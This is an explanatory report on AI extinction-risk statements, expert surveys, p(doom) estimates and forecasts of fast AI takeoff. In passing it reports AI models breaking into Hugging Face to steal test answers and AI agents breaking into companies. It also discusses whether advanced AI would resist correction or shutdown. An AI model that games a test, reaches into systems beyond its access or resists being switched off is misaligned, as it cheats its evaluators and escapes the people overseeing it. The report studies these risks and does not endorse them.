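The Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement on extinction risk was a single sentence, short enough for Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to read out in full in her annual address to the European Parliament that September. The pause letter was too long to quote this way. However, the statement's call for a "global priority" could mean anything from a speech to a treaty with inspectors, so nobody can say whether governments have done what the signers asked.

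### Red lines and a prohibition

In the autumn of 2025 organisers went back to making demands. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations on 22 September, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI developer or user may cross, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The campaign suggests examples of what could be banned, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, or having it pose as a human, but says it endorses no specific red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

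The signatories include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that builds language models. Kate Crawford also signed, nine years after calling worry about superintelligence a distraction from discrimination. She could sign without changing her mind, because a ban on mass surveillance is worth having whether or not machines ever escape control. The organisers say they review every signature before publishing it.

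UN officials took up the phrase, but governments did not follow. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for red lines and independent checks on AI, as Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reported. At the General Assembly on 22 September the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for an international framework for managing AI risks. Donald Trump told the same meeting that the United States rejected outright any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology (Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). On 24 November Guterres asked countries to develop the framework within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). That year would end about eleven months after the campaign's deadline, which now looks certain to pass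 without an agreement.

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released another statement, this one on superintelligence. More than 700 people had signed it at launch, according to SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). They included Hinton, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck.

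In the 30-word text, the signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably", and strong public support. Russell denied that this was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense". In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, he described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures.

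He has a point, because governments also keep new medicines off the market until the makers have shown that they work safely. But a regulator decides when a medicine has passed, and the statement does not say who would declare a scientific consensus or measure public support. If nobody can certify that these conditions have been met, the "prohibition", as the signers called it, would work much like a ban.

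It is also unclear what they want to prohibit. The announcement defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at *most* cognitive tasks, but the definition on the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* page is AI that significantly outperforms all humans at *essentially all* of them. A system that beat every human at mathematics, programming and law but could not manage a kindergarten class might be illegal under the first definition but not the second.

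### Pacing the Frontier

By 2026, organisations as well as individuals were signing statements. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) called for humans to stay in charge of AI. Its signers included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, 16 of them Nobel laureates, asked governments to prepare for the economic effects of much more powerful AI, as Guggenheim reported in a Washington policy newsletter.

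*Pacing the Frontier*, the year's most important statement, came from people who build AI. It appeared on 28 July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed one of the summer's break-ins, in which two of its models entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the incident alarmed people inside and outside the laboratories.

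The signers wrote that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control it. The Asilomar principles had asked for strict control of self-improving systems in 2017, when such systems were still hypothetical. The 2026 signers said the world still had no means to "deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such means.

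akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signers on the first day. It had 1,134 names, of which 533 belonged to employees of Anthropic, 330 to OpenAI, 191 to Google and 62 to Meta. Anthropic's influence may extend to the wording. In June, Nolan notes, the company had published research arguing that the world lacked the tools to deliberately pace AI's acceleration, which is very nearly what the statement says.

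In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi admired the letter's drafting. The organisers made it easier to sign by asking for preparations instead of an immediate slowdown, writing "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", and not spelling out the danger of extinction. Peter Wildeford, who leads policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signers he had spoken to did not want a pause.

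Nate Soares of MIRI thought the organisers were "still softpedaling". He said that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, officials would close it. Nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the bridge's potential to improve commutes. He also complained that "address emerging risks" could mean either stopping today's models from hacking companies or stopping tomorrow's from replacing humanity. thezvi agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous, but thought it was the right choice.

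The statement's ambiguity allowed people to sign who agreed on preparing for a slowdown but not on whether to have one, as their own comments show. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Vie McCoy, who looked forward to a galaxy shared with many artificial superintelligences, wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping". Amodei also signed, as did Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Amodei's company drew much attention in September.

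The word "pace" had no settled meaning. A week later, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposed defining it as controlling when developers within a given jurisdiction create AI above a specified level of capability. The paper began with rules for the United States alone, whereas the signers had asked for an international effort.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. OpenAI said that "at some point in the future" AI might be accelerating so fast that the world would need to pace it. More than three years earlier, the signers of the 2023 letter had quoted an OpenAI statement that also began with "at some point" and told the company that the point had arrived.

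The language of pacing still spread quickly. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators behind three state AI safety laws wrote that coordinated efforts "to pace the frontier" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They wanted the companies to agree on a framework immediately, which was more than the employees had asked for. Some leaders at the UN also called for pacing that month. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but asked for practical solutions.

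The employees had addressed their request to the US government, which was less receptive. Trump's speech at the UN sounded like a refusal of anything international. A week later, after a White House meeting with AI executives, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

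Organisers have also begun trying to reach legislators through voters. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a petition led by popular video makers, calls for a global slowdown "alongside a chorus of experts". The campaign asks signers for their postal code so that it can send each signature to the right representative.

### Statements on the other side

Researchers who rejected the framing of AI as an extinction risk also published joint statements. In July 2023, BCS, the British professional body for computing, released a letter signed by more than 1,300 people, which said that AI was not an existential threat to humanity and would be a force for good if people made the right decisions about it.

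That October, LeCun and Andrew Ng signed a statement organised by Mozilla. The signers argued that openness makes AI safer by letting outsiders examine it, and that tight control by a few companies would itself be dangerous.

The argument over open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, returned four days before *Pacing the Frontier*, in a letter that Microsoft organised and 235 companies signed. Willison (2026) discusses both in *Open letters about AI development*. The companies defended open-weight models and warned that relying on a few closed ones creates single points of failure. Nvidia and Amazon signed, and OpenAI joined later. Anthropic did not sign. It published a reply about the risk that people would misuse open-weight models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but said it had never advocated banning them.

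OpenAI thus backed both statements. The two are compatible, since one is about how fast companies develop the strongest models and the other is about who may have a copy. But a government would find it much harder to slow development if thousands of people could take a powerful model and improve it themselves. The companies have more obvious commercial reasons for their letter than most of the researchers had for theirs. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that open models run on.

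### What signatures can show

BCS collected more than three times as many signatures in 2023 as the Center for AI Safety's statement had at its launch. This doesn't show that experts rejected the fear of extinction by three to one, because signature counts depend on whom the organisers asked, how hard they tried and whether anyone could sign. The superintelligence statement, for example, grew from 700 prominent signatories to more than 134,000 of all kinds, and the institute's count at one stage included 5,000 from a campaign group's copy of the petition.

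Some of the six statements in the table share an organiser or prominent signatories, so together they are weaker evidence of expert agreement than six statements from separate groups would be. The Future of Life Institute organised three of them, and Hinton, Bengio and Russell all signed the extinction statement, the red-lines call and the superintelligence statement.

Organisers sometimes claim more than their evidence supports. When Max Tegmark launched the superintelligence statement, he said that "experts want to ban it". Many do, but a list of signers doesn't show how many experts saw the text and declined to sign. He also said that 95 percent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. That figure counts everyone in his institute's poll as opposed except the 5 percent who supported unregulated development. In the same poll, 64 percent wanted to hold off until scientists agreed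 that superintelligence was safe.

*Pacing the Frontier* is unusual because one can roughly work out what share of a known group signed. Andrew Trask divided the number of signers at each company by its staff on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

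Google DeepMind's share is probably too high, because the signers include people from other parts of Google. Someone who did not sign may have disagreed, been on holiday or never seen the text. Almost a quarter of the first day's signers withheld their names, which suggests that some saw a risk in signing. At Anthropic, where the chief executive's name was near the top of the list, some may have felt pressure to sign. The safest conclusion is that over a thousand people with inside knowledge, many of them senior, were worried enough to sign. This refutes the claim that only outsiders worry, but it does not show what a typical employee thinks.

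Critics often complain that the signers keep building the technology they warn about. The signers usually answer, as Musk told US governors in 2017, that a company that slows down alone will lose to its competitors. If two companies would each prefer that both slow down, but would rather race than slow down alone, each can honestly sign a call for a joint slowdown and keep racing.

An insincere company would also sign, since signing requires almost no sacrifice. O'Callahan (2026), who works at Google, responds to this concern in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*. He signed because he agreed with the text, and he believes that everyone he knows who signed was sincere. He suspects that critics talk about hidden motives partly because the possibility that the signatories are sincere frightens them. His testimony is some evidence of his colleagues' sincerity, but weaker evidence of chief executives'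 sincerity. His guess about the critics' fears is also much like the speculation about motives that he objects to.

A better test of signers' commitment is how they respond when a binding rule is proposed. OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that the centre helped to draft a year later. The company said that such rules should come from the federal government. That position is respectable, but it made the signature seem to mean little.

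It takes a survey to find out how common a view is. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a November 2026 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

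## What AI researchers and forecasters expect

Since 2016, several groups have surveyed AI researchers about when machines will outperform people and how that might turn out. Experts give very different answers to similar-sounding questions.

### What a p(doom) figure means

*P(doom)* is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Individual estimates cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100 percent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99 percent with LeCun's of effectively zero.

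Two people's figures may refer to different outcomes or different periods. Some people count only extinction, while others include a future in which humans survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. Ord's one in ten covered a century. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction above 10 percent within a decade, which implies a much higher risk per year, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026).

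People also attach different conditions to their p(doom) estimates. Suppose two people agree that there is a 50 percent chance of anyone building superintelligence this century, and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if someone does. If both ignore other causes of catastrophe, one may report a p(doom) of 20 percent, assuming superintelligence is built, while the other reports 10 percent without that assumption.

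The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) shows how large these effects can be. The institute, which studies prediction, runs a regular panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. They answered for two possible futures. In one, progress is slow and AI is merely a capable assistant. In the other, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. The median experts' answers were:

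| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The largest figure is 125 times the smallest, although both came from the same panel and concern the same event. A journalist could accurately report that experts see a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, or a 2 percent chance.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which surveyed people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reported the next two.

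All three surveys asked about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". This standard is demanding because it includes physical work. AI Impacts asked when such machines would be feasible, even if no one used them, and told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
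| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers who took part | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome, if HLMI exists | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Each respondent gave three estimates of when HLMI would arrive, such as a 10 percent chance within five years, 50 percent within 20 and 90 percent within 60. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's estimates and averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 50 percent in 2047, though individual respondents' estimates were often decades away from that year.

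The forecast date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the 14 months that included the launch of ChatGPT. AI Impacts had meanwhile widened its sample from two publication venues to six, but respondents from the original two gave very similar answers to those from the other four, so the shift seems to reflect a real change of opinion.

Respondents gave a median probability of 5 percent to outcomes that are "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". This median stayed the same while the forecast date for HLMI moved much closer, which is a little odd, because a nearer date leaves less time to prepare. Perhaps researchers don't think the danger depends on timing, or perhaps 5 percent is what people write down for something they consider unlikely but don't want to rule out. The mean, however, fell from 14 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2023, and the share of respondents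 who gave at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent.

In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of that group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more. Respondents disagreed about how fast AI should progress. About 35 percent said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 27 percent preferred the current speed and 39 percent wanted it faster. Opinion may have shifted by November 2026, when more than half of the respondents to another survey favoured slowing or stopping AI progress.

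AI Impacts also ran a survey in 2024 but does not appear to have published it. AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. Katja Grace, AI Impacts' lead researcher, replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results "should be out soon", but none seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The latest published figures are therefore three years old and date from before AI agents started breaking into companies.

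### How much the wording matters

Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey expected machines to be able to do all tasks by 2047, but all occupations only by 2116, 69 years later. These forecasts seem inconsistent, because jobs consist of tasks, and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. AI Impacts put the two questions to different random groups of respondents and found a gap of more than sixty years in all three of its surveys.

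Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents expected full automation to come later when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. Only those asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Those asked about occupations had first considered specific workers, such as truck drivers and surgeons, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Imagining a surgeon at work may make full automation seem further off. Some respondents may also have considered when employers would actually replace people, despite instructions not to.

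AI Impacts also varied the form of the question about HLMI. It asked half the respondents how many years it would take to reach a given probability of HLMI, such as 50 percent. It asked the other half for the probability of HLMI within a given number of years, such as 20. Both forms measure the same forecast, but the first put the 50 percent date 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. AI Impacts combined the answers for its headline date, which would have been 2040 using only the first form or 2057 using only the second.

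The questions about extinction had a similar problem. AI Impacts asked one group about AI advances causing human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and 47 percent put the probability at 10 percent or more. It asked another group about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and 51 percent put the probability at 10 percent or more. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the second group's answers should have been lower, because inability to control AI is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome.

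The most extreme case comes from an experiment that Ezra Karger and colleagues ran with college graduates in 2023. People who estimated existential risk from AI as a percentage gave a median answer of 5 percent. Others answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of rare events such as being struck by lightning, and their median was 1 in 15 million. The first estimate is 750,000 times the second.

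AI researchers are more used to numbers than most graduates, and Grace and colleagues found that those who had thought most about AI risk gave higher probabilities. But as far as the published surveys show, nobody has asked them the version of the question that uses lightning as a comparison. A p(doom) of 5 percent from a questionnaire is best read as "unlikely, but I take it seriously", and is much too fragile to use in a cost-benefit calculation.

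Changes between surveys are more trustworthy than the figures themselves, provided the wording stays the same. In 2023, researchers gave earlier dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) on both forms of the question than in the combined 2022 forecast, which put it 37 years away. Although their dates were little more than guesses, researchers had clearly become more impressed by AI.

### Objections to the surveys

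Several researchers criticized the 2023 survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some of them required respondents to assume that HLMI would eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. This is a fair criticism of the 5 percent in the table. It applies less to the separate extinction questions, which did not require this assumption and produced medians of 5 or 10 percent.

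Others objected that AI Impacts has received funding from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that counts AI among the main threats to humanity. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' views varied more than people think. The funders' interest probably helps explain why the questionnaire contains so much about extinction, but it could have influenced the answers of thousands of unconnected researchers only through the wording of the questions.

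Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, ignored her invitation to the survey because she doesn't generally answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that the people who replied were more junior or more eager to be heard. Grace and colleagues looked for such effects and found that most groups replied at similar rates and that seniority made little difference to the probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome. Only about 10 percent of respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so campaigners did not dominate the survey.

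That last figure supports another of Dietterich's complaints, that few respondents had carefully analyzed the risk. They were experts on machine learning, and their answers about the risk to humanity were quick opinions.

Surveys by other groups have produced somewhat lower figures. In 2019, a group led by the political scientist Baobao Zhang asked 524 machine learning researchers the same question about extremely bad outcomes, and their median answer was 2 percent. In 2022, 36 percent of 327 language technology researchers agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

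### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They argue that asking for the probability of a catastrophe hides the uncertainty and variety of scientific opinion, so they instead asked an open question about the one thing that worried each researcher most. Only about 3 percent named existential risk.

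Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes reading and sorting the 3,718 answers by hand. These were some of the results:

| Main worry | Share of answers |
| --- | --- |
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
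| Nothing | 1.4% |

Karanam's article answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not". The data don't support that, because when people can name only one worry out of dozens, each worry gets a small share. Almost 90 percent of the researchers also didn't mention malicious use, the most common answer, and that doesn't mean they were unconcerned about it.

The result is also compatible with a median p(doom) of 5 percent. A researcher who thinks AI will almost certainly spread misinformation, and gives extinction a 5 percent chance, may well name misinformation. In the AI Impacts survey, 86 percent of respondents thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any of the eleven dangers listed. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh for extreme concern. The two surveys thus found fairly similar concerns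 among researchers.

The categories also overlap, since an answer about losing control of AI might belong under existential risk, alignment and control, or disempowerment, which drew another 1.0 percent. Together these three make up as much as 8.4 percent of answers, about the same as misinformation. This is a small minority, so most AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, but they do not dismiss it either.

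### Why experts disagree

Field looked for the beliefs that separate worried experts from calm ones. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 replied. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a misbehaving machine, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control and would develop a drive to preserve itself.

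The clusters differ over the fourth premise in the popular books, that a capable machine resists correction. Field asked about the argument for this premise, Bostrom's reasoning about self-protection and resources, which is technically called *instrumental convergence*. Of the experts who replied, 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

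Field concludes that explaining these concepts would be a good place to start. He may be right, but the relationship could run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The sample is also weak, because nine in ten of the people he contacted did not reply, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme to which Field belonged.

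Respondents may be less polarised than the two clusters suggest. About 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These views can reasonably be held together, and at least a fifth of respondents must have held both.

People who work on the danger full time give much higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk surveyed attendees. The 59 who allowed publication of their answers gave a median probability of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and their answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. The question did not specify AI as the cause. Their median date for a 50 percent chance of AGI was 2033, with AGI defined as AI that can fully automate more than 90 percent of the roles in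 the 2025 economy.

The respondents know the arguments better than a typical machine learning researcher does. But someone who put the risk at one in a thousand would probably have chosen another career, and so would not have been invited. The median of 25 percent is the view of a committed group, and we can't tell from it how much their knowledge raised the figure and how much selection did.

*Superforecasters*, people with a measured record of accurate predictions, used to be less worried about AI than AI experts were. In a 2022 tournament organised by Karger and colleagues, superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38 percent that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100, while AI experts gave 3 percent. Superforecasters earned their record on questions that are settled within a few months or years, so it is unclear how far their skill extends to the end of the century. The Forecasting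 Research Institute's panel shows that by 2026 they were no longer the more sceptical group on every question about AI.

### The forecasting panel

The institute launched its panel in 2025 and regularly asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, in most of its early forecasts, the panel expected far less progress than the heads of AI companies, who were saying that superintelligence was imminent.

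The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts about AGI collected in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform nine in ten professionals on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. The median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert sees a one-in-four chance of it by 2039 and an even chance by 2050. Superforecasters expect it slightly sooner, with a median date of 2047.

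The 2050 figure leaves out the 20 percent chance that the panel never agrees this century, so it is not the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. Including that chance moves the date to about 2057, if one combines the medians and draws a straight line between the published points. That is later than the 2047 date from the 2023 survey, even though this definition is easier to satisfy than HLMI because it excludes physical work. The comparison does not show that experts have become more sceptical, because the two groups of experts, the questions and the methods all differ.

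Most of the panel expect AI to do serious harm at some point. The institute asked for the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62 percent for experts, 70 percent for superforecasters and 35 percent for the public. Forecasters thought that errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks were the most likely causes. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50 percent chance that such an event, if it occurs, will come by 2035.

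Yet experts are also more hopeful than the public. When the institute asked about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years, 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters expected it to be positive, compared with 42.0 percent of the public. The Pew Research Center has found a similar difference. An expert can expect that within 24 years AI will cause an accident that kills more than 50 people, such as a single airliner crash caused by faulty software, and still believe that the technology will do more good than harm. Experts most often compare AI's likely importance by 2040 with that of electricity, while the public's estimates are lower.

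In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The median forecast for deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 is about 500,000 under rapid progress and 1.65 million under slow progress, down from 2.5 million in 2023. But the forecasters expect little increase in life satisfaction in either case.

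If AI progress is rapid, experts expect people to live an extra ten years, but they also see a 10 percent chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100.

### A dispute over one question

The institute got into trouble for how it reported the answers to a question from its first wave. It had described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match for reality. The average expert predicted that 23 percent would choose rapid progress, which the institute reported as a 23 percent *chance* of rapid progress.

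A critic on an online forum pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55 percent of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55 percent chance of winning. An expert who was 51 percent sure of unmistakably rapid progress might answer 51, or might answer 100 because in the most likely future the whole panel would agree that progress had been rapid.

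The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the point and changed its wording in the report and in *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel. By then the mistake had spread. AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* says that experts put "23% odds" on rapid progress.

The critic also complained that even the slow scenario was fast, since it included AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a full day. Respondents who expected less progress than that had no option that matched their view. A member of the institute's staff replied that they could choose the slow scenario as the closest match. By late 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the slow scenario now looks reasonable or even cautious, at least for software.

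### Forecasts against events

Some of the shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. In a 2016 survey, researchers gave even odds that AI would outperform people at writing high-school essays by 2026. This was somewhat pessimistic, since ChatGPT was writing passable essays by the end of 2022. They also expected AI to drive trucks better than people by 2027, which has not yet been settled. AI Impacts compared forecasts for 18 individual tasks from the 2016 survey with those from later years, and found that respondents had moved 15 of them to later dates.

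Respondents to the 2023 survey gave their longest forecasts for mathematics. In an earlier version of the paper on the survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that respondents thought AI was 22 years from proving theorems worth publishing in top journals. They expected it to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each.

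In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), two organisations behind the proof-checking software endorsed the proof the next day.

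Researchers had predicted a date more than twenty years too late for something that was only three years away. Alpöge guided the search, so the AI may not deserve sole credit, although he says Claude made a crucial suggestion. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), a question on the prediction site Metaculus, has stricter conditions. It requires an AI that works independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal, and the median date given by seventeen forecasters was December 2035. The Riemann proof does not meet those conditions.

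In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts when AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or "substantially assist" humans in solving one (*Wave 2*, 2025). Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance of this happening by 2040. It happened about a year after the survey. That doesn't refute the forecast, since the median expert thought the event more likely than not. But someone who sees a 40 percent chance that it won't happen by 2040 probably doesn't expect it within a year.

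The panel also underestimated the speed of progress in software. METR measures how long a human expert would need for the tasks that AI can complete with 80 percent success. In the spring of 2026 the panel's median expert expected the record to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

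The fullest check covers a single year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the predictions of 421 volunteers with what happened in 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters gave it more than a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Their median forecasts included these:

| | At the start | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
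| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple tasks on a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

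The forecasters predicted benchmark results well, except in cybersecurity, where AI improved much faster than they expected. They were worse at predicting effects outside the laboratory. Although they were unusually bullish about AI, they underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make biological or similar weapons, and OpenAI did raise it.

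People who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 predicted the next year's AI test scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. Accuracy on such short-range questions is therefore little help in judging whose long-range forecast, let alone whose p(doom), deserves more trust. People who agree on how quickly AI will learn to fix software can still disagree about whether it will one day resist being switched off.

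The forecasters' other large error was overestimating public concern about technology. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and a few expected more than 5 percent because they thought job losses and safety fears would cause alarm. The actual figure barely changed that year.

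## Fast transformation or slow adoption

Forecasters can agree on the year AI will match top human experts and still disagree sharply about the decade that follows. Some think AI will improve itself within months and then remake industry and warfare, while others think companies, hospitals and courts will take a generation to work out how to use it. The best-known statements of both views appeared in 2024 and 2025, and events in 2026 give the first serious evidence about each.

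### The fast view

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. According to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis, he says he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and the company treated this as a leak. He then launched an AGI investment fund alongside a 165-page series of essays, so he had a financial interest in his own forecast.

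Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". His argument about what would happen next has three premises:

1. AI will be able to do the work of AI researchers.
2. Once it does, AI will improve much faster.
3. The resulting ability will soon turn into economic and military power.

He defends the first premise in the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*. AI researchers read papers, think of ideas, test them on a computer and interpret the results. An AI system would not need robots or a chemistry laboratory to do this work. In addition, several of the field's biggest advances were simple tricks, such as adding the input of one stage of a network to its output.

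His case for the second premise is mostly arithmetic. By his estimate, better methods had been making the same computing power about three times as effective each year, or roughly 100,000 times over a decade. He expected AI companies to have enough chips by about 2027 to run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, compared with a few hundred people at a leading laboratory. He claimed only a tenfold speed-up in research, which would fit a decade of progress into a year, rather than a millionfold one, because all those researchers would have to share the same computers for their experiments.

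Aschenbrenner supported the third premise with an analogy to nuclear weapons. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima was about as destructive as a large bombing raid, but seven years later the hydrogen bomb was a thousand times more powerful. He thought superintelligence would likewise be far more powerful than AGI. He expected it to solve robotics, speed up the other sciences and give its owners a decisive military advantage, so he wanted the United States to develop it before China.

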